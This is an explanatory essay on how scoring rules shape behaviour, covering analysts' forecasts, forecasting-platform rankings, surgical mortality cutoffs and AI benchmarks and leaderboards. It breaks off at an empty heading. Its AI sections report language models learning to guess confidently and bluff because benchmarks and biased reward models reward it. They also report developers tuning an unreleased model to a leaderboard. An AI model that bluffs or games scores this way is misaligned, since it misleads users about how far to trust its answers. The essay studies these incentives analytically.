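Analysts also choose which of their forecasts to publish. Nearly all of them estimate a company's earnings several years ahead to work out what its shares are worth. Balashov and Pisciotta (2019), in *Long-Horizon Forecasts*, ask why so few publish these estimates. The 2024 version of the paper covers 6.8 million forecasts of annual earnings from 1994 to 2016. In a typical year, 52% of analysts published at least one forecast for two or more years ahead, and 14% published at least one for three or more.

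Publishing early damages an analyst's accuracy record. As a percentage of actual earnings, the error in forecasts made at least three years ahead was 49 points larger than in the same analyst's later forecasts for the same company and year. If the company earned $2.00 a share, that is about a dollar of additional error. For forecasts made at least two years ahead, the extra error was 42 points.

Employers don't seem to fully allow for this. The study found that analysts with less accurate forecasts 12 to 18 months ahead had worse careers, even after it accounted for the accuracy of their shorter forecasts. It didn't test this directly at three years, because too few analysts publish forecasts that far ahead to compare.

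Balashov and Pisciotta explain the choice by the same trade-off between accuracy and publicity that Laster and colleagues applied to bold forecasts. An analyst who is right three years early stands out, which can help the employer win clients. The large investment banks need this publicity less, since they already have most of the big clients and earn money from other services. Smaller brokers depend more on trading commissions, so they should be more willing to accept errors in exchange for publicity.

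The data mostly fit the expectation that analysts with a reputation to protect are less likely to publish long-range forecasts. Analysts outside seven leading investment banks were about 11 percentage points more likely than those inside them to publish a forecast three or more years ahead, though the gap was only 5 points under a second definition of a prestigious employer and 2 points under a third. Within the seven banks, All-Stars were 4.7 points less likely than their colleagues to publish one.

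On Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from many kinds of people, analysts at brokers were 26 percentage points more likely to forecast over a year ahead than analysts at investment funds. Unlike the fund analysts, broker analysts publish research to attract clients. Only 16% of the forecasts were made that early.

Balashov and Pisciotta find that analysts who published long forecasts were less likely to move to a top broker, though one would expect the opposite if they were publishing to show off their own skill. They were also less likely to lose their jobs. In the 2024 version of their paper, these analysts' chance of leaving the industry within a year was 6.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 17%, and they were more likely to be voted All-Stars. These results don't show that publishing long forecasts caused the differences, because analysts who do it may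 serve their clients better in other ways.

The All-Star result suggests that a client poll rewards analysts for sharing their long-range thinking, whereas a ranking that counts every error rewards them for keeping it private. Even a ranking that scores only near-term forecasts might discourage analysts from looking further ahead. *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* finds that near-term accuracy falls as analysts forecast further ahead, though less so for experienced analysts.

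### Skipping questions and copying the crowd

Forecasting platforms let participants choose their questions, so the platforms have to decide how to compare people who answered different ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that the two obvious methods fail in opposite ways.

The first way to handle skipped questions is to average each person's scores over the questions they answered. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Even if they know that a new question has exactly a 70% chance of a yes, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, which would make their average worse. In general, someone whose average is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question with a probability between *p* and 1 − *p*. Since 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, this forecaster should skip everything between 20% and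 80%.

Any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen the same forecaster's average of 0.16, whatever the outcome. The best possible score for a 45% forecast, for example, is 0.45², or about 0.20, when the event doesn't happen.

A platform can adjust for difficulty by subtracting the crowd's score on each question, but averaging these differences still gives forecasters a reason to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. Answering 0% beats the crowd by a few thousandths of a point at most, while good forecasters typically beat it by more than 0.05. The forecaster is better off looking for a question where the crowd has made a bigger mistake. Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge that this may be a good use of time, but it leaves the crowd's small errors uncorrected.

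The second method is to add up the differences instead of averaging them. Skipping a question then earns nothing, and copying the crowd earns a little. For example, if two people forecast 60% and 80%, a third who knows nothing about the subject can earn a little by copying their average of 70%.

| Outcome | Average Brier score of the two | Copier's Brier score | Copier's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
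| The event happens | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Whichever way a question resolves, someone who copies the average forecast gets a better Brier score than the individual forecasters get on average, unless they all agree. The gain per question is tiny, but it adds up over a thousand questions.

At that time, Metaculus ranked people by accumulated points. Sempere and Lawsen thought a newcomer who copied the community's median could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community's forecast.

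Writers disagree about how much harm copying does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes one defense, that a platform benefits from having many predictions and people who repeat the existing forecast don't change it. But they make the forecast look more certain than it should, because it seems to have more independent support. Sempere and Lawsen add that copies make the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, since people who copy rarely return to update. If 20 people update their forecasts after news breaks, they will move an average of 40 forecasts much more than an average of 400.

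### The current rules at Metaculus

Metaculus replaced its points system in late 2023 and now uses both methods. In an essay on its scoring choices, Metaculus says that when it tried ranking people by their average Peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's, the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, which only shifted the top places to people who had answered between 30 and 40.

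If someone has too few questions, Metaculus adds imaginary ones with a score of zero. According to its medal rules, the minimum was originally 40 questions and is now 30, and a forecast that stands for half of a question's lifetime counts as half a question. Someone who averages +60 on five questions therefore gets 300 ÷ 30, or +10, and ranks below someone who averages +20 on 60 questions.

A minimum number of questions removes the advantage of stopping after a few lucky answers, but people who have passed the minimum can still gain by skipping. A forecaster who has averaged +20 over 40 questions might expect to score +5 on another. Answering it would lower the average to about 19.6, which is a reason to skip it if a medal depends on the average. For tournament medals, Metaculus adds up Peer scores and counts a blank as zero, so answering the same question would raise the total from 800 to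 805.

Copying can also raise a forecaster's score in tournaments, since the community's forecast has a positive Peer score on average. To discourage it, Metaculus hides the community's forecast on many tournament questions at first. When Metaculus wrote its essay, it hid the forecast for two or three days on most questions and for weeks on some tournament questions. Someone who waits three days and then copies the crowd on a 90-day question misses only about 3% of the question's lifetime. Hiding the forecast for longer would deter more copying, but the public would have to wait longer to see it.

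Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* suggests another approach, which is to treat a blank as if the person had forecast the community's median. People would then gain nothing by copying the crowd or by skipping a question just because it is hard, and they would have a reason to answer whenever they expected to beat the crowd. The drawback is that forecasting first would earn no special reward.

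### How the score for a blank changes the best strategy

The same choice arises on a test with right and wrong answers. Suppose someone is 90% sure of their answers to five questions and 50% sure of their answers to another five. The table compares answering all ten with answering only the five surer ones.

| Scoring rule | Answers all ten | Answers the surer five | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
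| Percentage right among questions answered | 70% | 90% | Skip |
| 1 point if right, 0 if wrong or blank | 7 points | 4.5 points | Answer |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 if blank | 4 points | 4 points | Tie |
| 1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 if blank | −2 points | 3 points | Skip |

The person's knowledge is the same in every row. Under the first rule, people maximize their expected score by answering only the question they are surest of, which is why a ranking that uses this rule needs a minimum number of answers. Under the second, a blank scores the same as an error, so guessing always raises the expected score, however small the chance of being right.

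A penalty for wrong answers lets the organizer choose how sure people should be before they answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Someone with confidence *p* can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the organizer sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

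*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

If a right answer earns 1 point and a skipped question earns 0, a confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, for a wrong answer. Someone who is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.6), while someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2 (0.7 − 0.9). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Anyone who compiles safety scores for AI companies must similarly decide how to score results that a company hasn't published.

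The formula assumes that people want the highest expected score. Someone who cares only about finishing first may still guess when behind, as in the forecasting contests. This matters less on a test with thousands of questions, where luck mostly evens out.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers have been training their models for the second rule in the table. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model gives as fact. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

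Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in the text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

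A model could still learn to say "I don't know" in the second stage, when developers refine its behavior. But most of the benchmarks they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses will score higher. If it is unsure about 20% of the questions and guesses right on a quarter of them, guessing adds 5 percentage points to its score.

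New tests for hallucination won't fix this by themselves, in their view, because a developer would still lose points for honesty on all the other benchmarks. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead. The instructions would state a confidence threshold *t* and the matching penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), so that models know when a guess is worth making. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

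The argument shows that common benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores. Reward models, which are AI systems that developers often use in place of human judges to score a model's answers during training, may have a similar effect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), four reward models scored a right answer that sounded unsure above a plainly stated wrong one only 25% to 47% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems. A correction for this bias raised the range to 51% to 78%. A model trained with biased reward models could learn to bluff even if nobody published a leaderboard, so better benchmarks may solve only part of the problem.

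Developers can also change the reward for guessing in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives both an answer and a confidence level, *q*. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty for the squared gap between *q* and that result. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

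*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

The model scores best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its true confidence. If that answer has probability *p* of being right, it scores *p*² on average. Giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence would avoid the Brier penalty but score 0, which is lower whenever the model has any chance of being right. The model still guesses, but its reported confidence shows the user how far to trust the guess.

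### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that penalizes wrong guesses but not refusals. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so guessing improves the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

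Artificial Analysis also ranks models by accuracy, the percentage of all questions they get right, and by hallucination rate. It defines hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. The invented examples below show how much the winner depends on the measure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
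|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50% | 44% | 6% | 88% | +6 | −82 |
| Cautious | 36% | 32% | 32% | 50% | +4 | −60 |
| Mostly silent | 2% | 1% | 97% | 1% | +1 | −1 |

The bold model has the highest accuracy and the best score when the penalty is 1. The mostly silent model has the lowest hallucination rate and the best score when the penalty is 3, despite being nearly useless. The other two could avoid a negative score at that penalty by answering only when their confidence is at least 75%, but only if the penalty is specified in advance. That is a good reason to put it in the instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

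The real rankings differ in the same way. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. According to *AA-Omniscience*, only three models scored above zero overall, and those three gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a score of 4.8 because it combined 36% accuracy with one of the lowest hallucination rates.

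Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The rate was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro won because it answered more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the right answer. A penalty of 1 discourages only guesses that are more likely wrong than right, and a model that answers enough other questions correctly can make many such guesses and still score well.

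By April 2026, the highest accuracy had reached 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. In June, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small is unlikely to know more than the leading ones, so the result shows how easily a model can score well on hallucination rate by declining to answer.

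Grok's hallucination rate fell from 64% to 17% within about five months of the benchmark's launch, the most suggestive sign that a developer responded to it. But xAI may already have been working on the problem or responding to users' complaints, and one developer's progress isn't enough to establish what the benchmark contributed. Google's next model after Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such change, though it came out too soon after the launch for the benchmark to have influenced it much. Anthropic's models already had low rates when the benchmark appeared.

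Developers could also have raised their scores by training on the benchmark's published questions, but there is little sign of that. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the public questions with their scores on private ones. It found a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

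## Timing: when forecasts, outcomes and results are recorded

People who choose which questions to answer can often also choose when to answer, and later answers are usually more accurate. The date forecasters receive their scores can also affect what they report, and the date a ranking stops counting deaths can affect how doctors treat a patient.

### Waiting to forecast

Suppose analysts' forecasts of a company's annual earnings typically miss by 20 cents a share when made in January and by 4 cents when made in December. Analyst A forecasts in January and misses by 12 cents. Analyst B waits until December, reads everyone else's forecasts and misses by 5 cents. A ranking by size of error puts B first, although A did much better than usual for January and B did worse than usual for December.

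Analysts hold forecasts back, but the best-documented reasons have little to do with rankings. Joshi (2013), in *Analyst Pessimism and Forecast Timing (Digest Summary)*, describes a study of annual earnings forecasts by 14,240 analysts between 1989 and 2010. Analysts who first forecast a company's annual earnings in the six months before the earnings announcement were more pessimistic than those who had started earlier, even when both groups' forecasts came from the same period.

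The delay was more common for companies whose shares could be sold short cheaply and at relatively low risk. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. An analyst who only wanted a smaller error would gain from waiting whether or not short selling was easy. The study links the delay to trading commissions, since a pessimistic forecast can bring in orders from short sellers. But waiting may also have made the pessimists more accurate, so the study doesn't rule out that they waited partly to improve their rankings.

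Analysts can also leave an old forecast in place after learning something new. Philip Berger, Charles Ham and Zachary Kaplan examined 847,471 analyst reports from 1999 to 2016, according to Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls*. They found that analysts with good news often raised their share price target, or told clients to expect earnings above the forecast, without raising the forecast.

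*Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that analysts had a 19.5% chance of lowering their forecast for the current quarter and a 13% chance of raising it. The pattern reversed for price targets and forecasts of later earnings, with an 11.2% chance of an increase and a 9.3% chance of a cut. If bad news alone explained the lower quarterly forecasts, price targets should have fallen too.

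Berger and colleagues think analysts do this to please company managers, who like to beat forecasts and can give analysts access to information. An accuracy ranking should discourage it, because the analyst knowingly leaves a forecast too low. Chicago Booth also reports that analysts were less likely to revise a forecast when doing so would move it away from the consensus, which does fit with analysts fearing for their reputations. Hong and colleagues' finding that junior analysts publish later than veterans fits too, though juniors may simply need more time.

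An organizer can remove the advantage of waiting by collecting everyone's forecasts on the same date, before anyone sees the others, but then nobody can respond to later news. The organizer can instead compare each forecast only with others made at the same time. In the example, A's error is 40% below the January norm and B's is 25% above the December norm, so A ranks first.

A platform that lets forecasters update their predictions can average their scores over the life of a question, as Metaculus does. If someone beats the other forecasters by 20 points on each of the last 50 days of a 100-day question, and the first 50 days count as zero, their final score is 10.

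### When an early answer brings an early reward

Forecasters may also distort a forecast because of when they expect to be scored. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if an event can happen early, forecasters are paid as soon as the outcome is known, and they prefer to be paid sooner.

Their example is a best-of-three series in which Alice has already beaten Bob once. The question is whether Alice will win the series. If each remaining match is a coin flip, there are three possibilities:

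- Alice wins the second match and the series ends (50%).
- Alice loses the second match and wins the third (25%).
- Alice loses both (25%).

The honest forecast is 75%. Suppose the forecaster cares 1.5 times as much about a score that arrives after the second match as about one that arrives after the third. This is very impatient, but it makes the effect easy to see. The first possibility then has a weight of 75 instead of 50, while the others keep their weights of 25. The possibilities in which Alice wins have a combined weight of 100 out of 125, so the forecaster's best forecast is 80%.

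| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Same, with early scores weighted 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (honest) | 0.1875 | 0.203 |
| 80% | 0.1900 | 0.200 |

Lower is better, so the exaggerated forecast is less accurate but suits the impatient forecaster more. In general, let *p* be the chance that Alice wins the series, *e* the chance that she wins it early, and *r* the extra weight on an early score. The forecaster chooses the report *G* that minimizes

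(*p* + *er*)(1 − *G*)² + (1 − *p*)*G*².

The minimum is at

*G* = (*p* + *er*)/(1 + *er*).

This equals *p* only if the forecaster is indifferent to delay or Alice can't win early. If the question is whether Bob will win, the bias is reversed because Bob can lose early but can't win early, so the forecaster says 20% instead of 25%. When an event could either happen early or become impossible early, the direction of the bias depends on the details.

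Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for questions about when something will happen. Suppose an event is certain to occur within ten years and equally likely at any time. An honest forecaster gives it a 50% chance of happening in the first five years. Under a standard scoring rule for such forecasts, someone who discounts the future by 10% a year does best by reporting 62%. An infinitely impatient forecaster would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

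### The test on Metaculus

Metaculus awards most of its points soon after it knows the outcome, so Hoga and Lehmann could look for this bias in its records. They compared 775 questions that could only resolve on a set date, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election, with 798 open-date questions, where the event could happen at any time before a deadline. One open-date question was whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Russia and Crimea before 2024. They kept only questions whose deadlines had passed, because otherwise the data would have included events that happened early but not similar events that never happened.

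The main analysis used 215,581 forecasts by 202 people who had each forecast at least 40 questions of both kinds, fixed-date and open-date. When they gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the fixed-date events happened, compared with 17.1% of the open-date events. For events that happened 70% of the time, the fitted model implies an average forecast of about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on open-date ones.

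The two kinds of questions also differ in topic. Elections accounted for 25.3% of the fixed-date forecasts and 2.8% of the open-date ones, while Russia accounted for 1.0% and 10.3% respectively. Hoga and Lehmann therefore gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were underrepresented in each group. They also compared each person's open-date forecasts with the same person's fixed-date forecasts, in case the two kinds of questions attracted different people. Neither step changed the result much.

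They also repeated the analysis with only the first or only the last forecast each person made on a question. The bias should be larger in first forecasts, because the payment is further off, but it was only slightly larger, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even with these controls, another possible explanation is that people honestly overestimate how likely things are to change. Most open-date questions are about whether something new will happen, so a forecaster who expects too much change will give forecasts that are too high, however the platform pays.

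Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reverses when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. On 197 such questions, including whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, forecasts tended to be lower than on fixed-date questions with similar results, though the pattern was less clear. They think a cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse, but an exaggerated belief in change would. Someone who puts the chance of war at 40% when it is 30% also puts the chance of peace too low, at 60% instead of 70%. Also, most of the 197 questions were about sports and other competitions, where people may make different mistakes.

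The bias also seems too large for impatience to be the whole explanation. According to the formula above, forecasters who believed 70% would report 79% only if they valued an early score about 1.6 times as much as one at the deadline, even if every event that happened did so early. That is a strong preference when the average forecast covered only 227 days, although forecasters may also enjoy being proved right soon. Hoga and Lehmann, however, suspect that their study understates the effect of impatience on longer forecasts, partly because people like to be honest.

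An experiment could test this by giving some forecasters their scores when the event happens and others only at the deadline. The bias should disappear in the second group if impatience causes it.

Hoga and Lehmann also prefer the remedy of rewarding everyone on a fixed date. For a question about whether something will happen before 2030, the platform would withhold scores until 2030 even if the event happened in 2027. It could also ask about several earlier deadlines so that forecasters don't have to wait years for any reward. But a platform can't delay informal rewards, such as the credit a commentator gets when a war they predicted starts. A commentator who predicted peace may never get any credit.

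The alternatives are harder to use. Larger rewards for later outcomes would cancel out forecasters' impatience only if the platform knew how impatient each one was. Correcting forecasts afterwards requires knowing how much people exaggerate. If the platform stopped scoring forecasts, people would lose the incentive to be accurate as well as the incentive to exaggerate.

### Deaths just after day 30

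Many measures of surgical quality count deaths within 30 days of the operation. Critics worry that surgeons keep dying patients on life support until the 30 days are over. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of this in 595,089 US hospital admissions for major heart surgery from 2005 to 2009. They estimated the risk of dying in the hospital on each day after the operation and found that the pattern changed around day 6 and again around day 30.

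The first change probably separates routine recoveries from complicated ones. Maxwell and colleagues found no clear medical reason for the second, an abrupt rise in deaths. They suggested that doctors might be responding to the 30-day measure, but said further studies were needed to establish the cause. The date of the rise is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from day 20 to day 35. If the rise began on day 22, it would be hard to attribute to doctors waiting for day 31.

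Patients who are still in the hospital after a month are also unusually sick. *In-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery*, by Mazzeffi, Zivot and colleagues, studied 18,348 heart surgery patients at one center and found that most deaths came in the first week and that the odds of dying were 3.3% higher for each day a patient stayed. This could explain a gradual increase in risk among the patients who remain, but not a sudden one.

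Later studies found no jump in deaths immediately after day 30. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample...*, describe one such study, by May Hua and others, of bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts, which both published results. This evidence is more relevant because surgeons in those states had the strongest reason to wait until after day 30.

Qiu and colleagues compared death rates on days 26–30 and days 31–35 at 158 US hospitals, using 1.7 million surgical admissions. No hospital had a statistically significant increase, but their test probably couldn't have detected one. Because they were testing so many hospitals, they required a *p*-value of 0.00029 or less. They describe comparing five daily rates with five others, using a test that considers only the order of the rates. Even if all five later rates were higher than all five earlier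 ones, the *p*-value would be about 0.004, more than ten times that threshold. Their survival curve for all hospitals combined is more informative and shows no obvious drop around day 30, though it mixes every kind of surgery and leaves out deaths after discharge.

Whether waiting helps a surgeon also depends on which deaths the measure counts. In 2015 the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health care quality, considered appeals against two measures of deaths after bypass surgery. According to *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015), critics said that hospitals could keep patients alive until day 31 and only then switch to comfort care. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons replied that its own measure counts every death during the hospital stay, however late, as well as deaths after discharge up to day 30.

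| Death | Hospital deaths only | Deaths within 30 days only | Both, as the Society counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hospital on day 31 | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| At home on day 20 | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| At home on day 31 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The Society's reply is a good defense of its own measure, but the measure from the federal agency that runs Medicare stopped counting deaths at 30 days. The agency argued that a uniform period makes hospitals easier to compare, and that counting only deaths in the hospital would favor hospitals that can discharge patients to other facilities sooner.

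Another of the appeals, a commentary by the surgeon Margaret Schwarze and colleagues, cites research in which surgeons who worried about reports of their results were more likely to refuse to withdraw life support after an operation. This suggests reporting can affect decisions about dying patients, even if it doesn't produce a visible jump in deaths on day 31.

### A hospital that watched the date

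In 2019 ProPublica obtained recordings of meetings in which the heart transplant team at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey discussed keeping a patient alive for the sake of its statistics. The patient had been in a vegetative state since his transplant in September 2018. The program's director said the team would "need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", the date of the next report on survival rates. He also told staff not to offer the family comfort care until September, a year after the operation.

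Federal regulators judged transplant programs on the share of patients who survived for a year, and could end Medicare funding for programs that did badly. Six of the hospital's 38 heart transplant patients from 2018 had already died, leaving a survival rate of 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. The national rate was about 91.5%.

The hospital said that excerpts from long medical discussions could mislead out of context. ProPublica reported that federal inspectors later found no evidence that doctors had told the patient's next of kin how poor his prognosis was. The hospital said its staff had communicated with the family repeatedly. The evidence for the motive comes from the recordings, not the inspectors' findings. The case shows that a cutoff can influence care when a program's survival is at stake, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

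### Longer follow-up

Counting deaths over a longer period makes it harder to improve results by keeping patients alive until the cutoff has passed, and it includes deaths that a 30-day measure misses. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer surgery in Japan. Only 39% to 53% of the deaths related to surgery occurred within 30 days, and it took 120 to 150 days to include at least 90% of them. *Outcome of cardiac surgery in patients with congenital heart disease in England* found that deaths after surgery were 40% to 50% higher than the 30-day figure.

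Measuring deaths over a longer period may not change hospitals' relative positions much. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached that conclusion for bypass surgery in New York in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*. CMS, the Medicare agency, has also drafted a longer measure, the *90-day CABG Mortality Measure*. Any single cutoff creates some incentive to wait until it passes, so Schwarze and colleagues suggest reporting survival at several points, including 60 days and six months. A hospital that only postponed deaths past day 30 would then look good at the first date and worse at the next.

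### When AI developers publish

AI developers choose when to release a model and when to publish its benchmark results. Suppose a developer's model scores 70 in March, when a rival leads with 72, and the developer expects to reach 74 by May. By waiting until May, it could launch in first place instead of second. A developer that is ahead in March has an incentive to publish before its rival improves.

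Release dates alone can't show whether developers act on these incentives. A developer might wait until May because it is still finishing safety tests, finding enough computing power or preparing to launch a product. Internal records would be better evidence if they showed that a model was ready earlier and that the developer held it back until it could beat the leader. A leaderboard's operators could make timing less useful by testing every developer's latest public model on dates they set, although developers would still decide which models to make public by then.

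## Entering many versions and tuning to the test on AI leaderboards

AI developers can choose which results to publish and when. If a developer tests ten versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score, that score will usually be too high, even if all ten versions are equally good. Developers can also train a model for the test itself, which may or may not make it more useful.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

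A score based on a limited number of votes or questions is partly luck. For a single entry, good and bad luck are equally likely, so the score is right on average. The highest of several scores tends to be too high, because it usually belongs to an entry that was lucky.

The size of the excess depends on the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves a score. After about 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, an Arena score has a standard error of about 11 points. The table shows what a developer can expect if it enters several versions that each have a true score of 1200.

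| Versions entered | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1217 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1222 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1225 |

The first few versions entered bring most of the gain in score. A gain of 22 points is small, since a model with a true lead of that size would win only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

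The same arithmetic applies to tests with right and wrong answers, including safety tests. On a 500-question test, a model that would get 70% right in the long run has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the best score among ten equally good versions would average about 73%. In practice the excess would be smaller, because the versions answer the same questions, and an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together.

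Developers also have good reasons to test several versions, since some really are better than others. Suppose the versions' true scores and the luck in their measured scores each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then score about 24 points above the average version. On average, half of that lead is a real improvement that users will get, and half is luck.

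### Private testing before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers tested models on Arena. Their data covered 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that users saw one of these models less often than rival companies' models.

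"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified who was testing privately on Arena by collecting votes from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. Models can get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The paper attributed ten private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Developers didn't have to make every version public, so they could withhold the weaker results.

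If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, with standard errors of 11 points, the highest-scoring one would have scored about 22 points too high on average. Meta's actual gain is unknown because the versions probably differed in quality and Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores.

They also tested the effect directly by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

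Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own models can record every request that Arena's users send to them. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of all votes, while no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%.

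Singh and colleagues also found a problem in how Arena retired models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, but only 47 were on the official list of retired models. Arena compares models through shared opponents, which works less well if users' requests change after some models have left. In a simulation with four models, the researchers gradually shifted the votes from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the positions of all four.

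### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle. Large companies tested more because they built more models. Arena had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once. The absence of academic labs is consistent with that, but those labs may have had fewer models to test.

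Arena also said, correctly, that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. If each score had a standard error of 11 points, more than a quarter of identical pairs would differ by at least 17 points. But with chance differences that large, a developer can gain a few places by entering the same model twice and keeping the better score.

The two sides differ most on how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues estimate a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20, but these estimates come from the same simulation and can't both be right. Arena replied that the numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

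Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, versions can also differ in true quality, so some of the predicted gain would be real. Arena sees finding the better version as a benefit: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

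One disagreement is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data. It put the share for open models at 40.9%. The published study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% together, which is close to Arena's figure.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A few weeks before the study came out, the leaderboard's entry for Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick was an "experimental" version that differed from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups so that people could judge its answers, and said it would add the released version to the leaderboard.

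In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data to AI developers, this version was asked what time it was and responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a direct answer.

If voters really preferred the experimental version's answers, its high score could have been accurate for that version. The mistake was to treat the score as evidence about the different model that the public could use, and more votes would not have fixed that.

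### Arena's rules in late 2026

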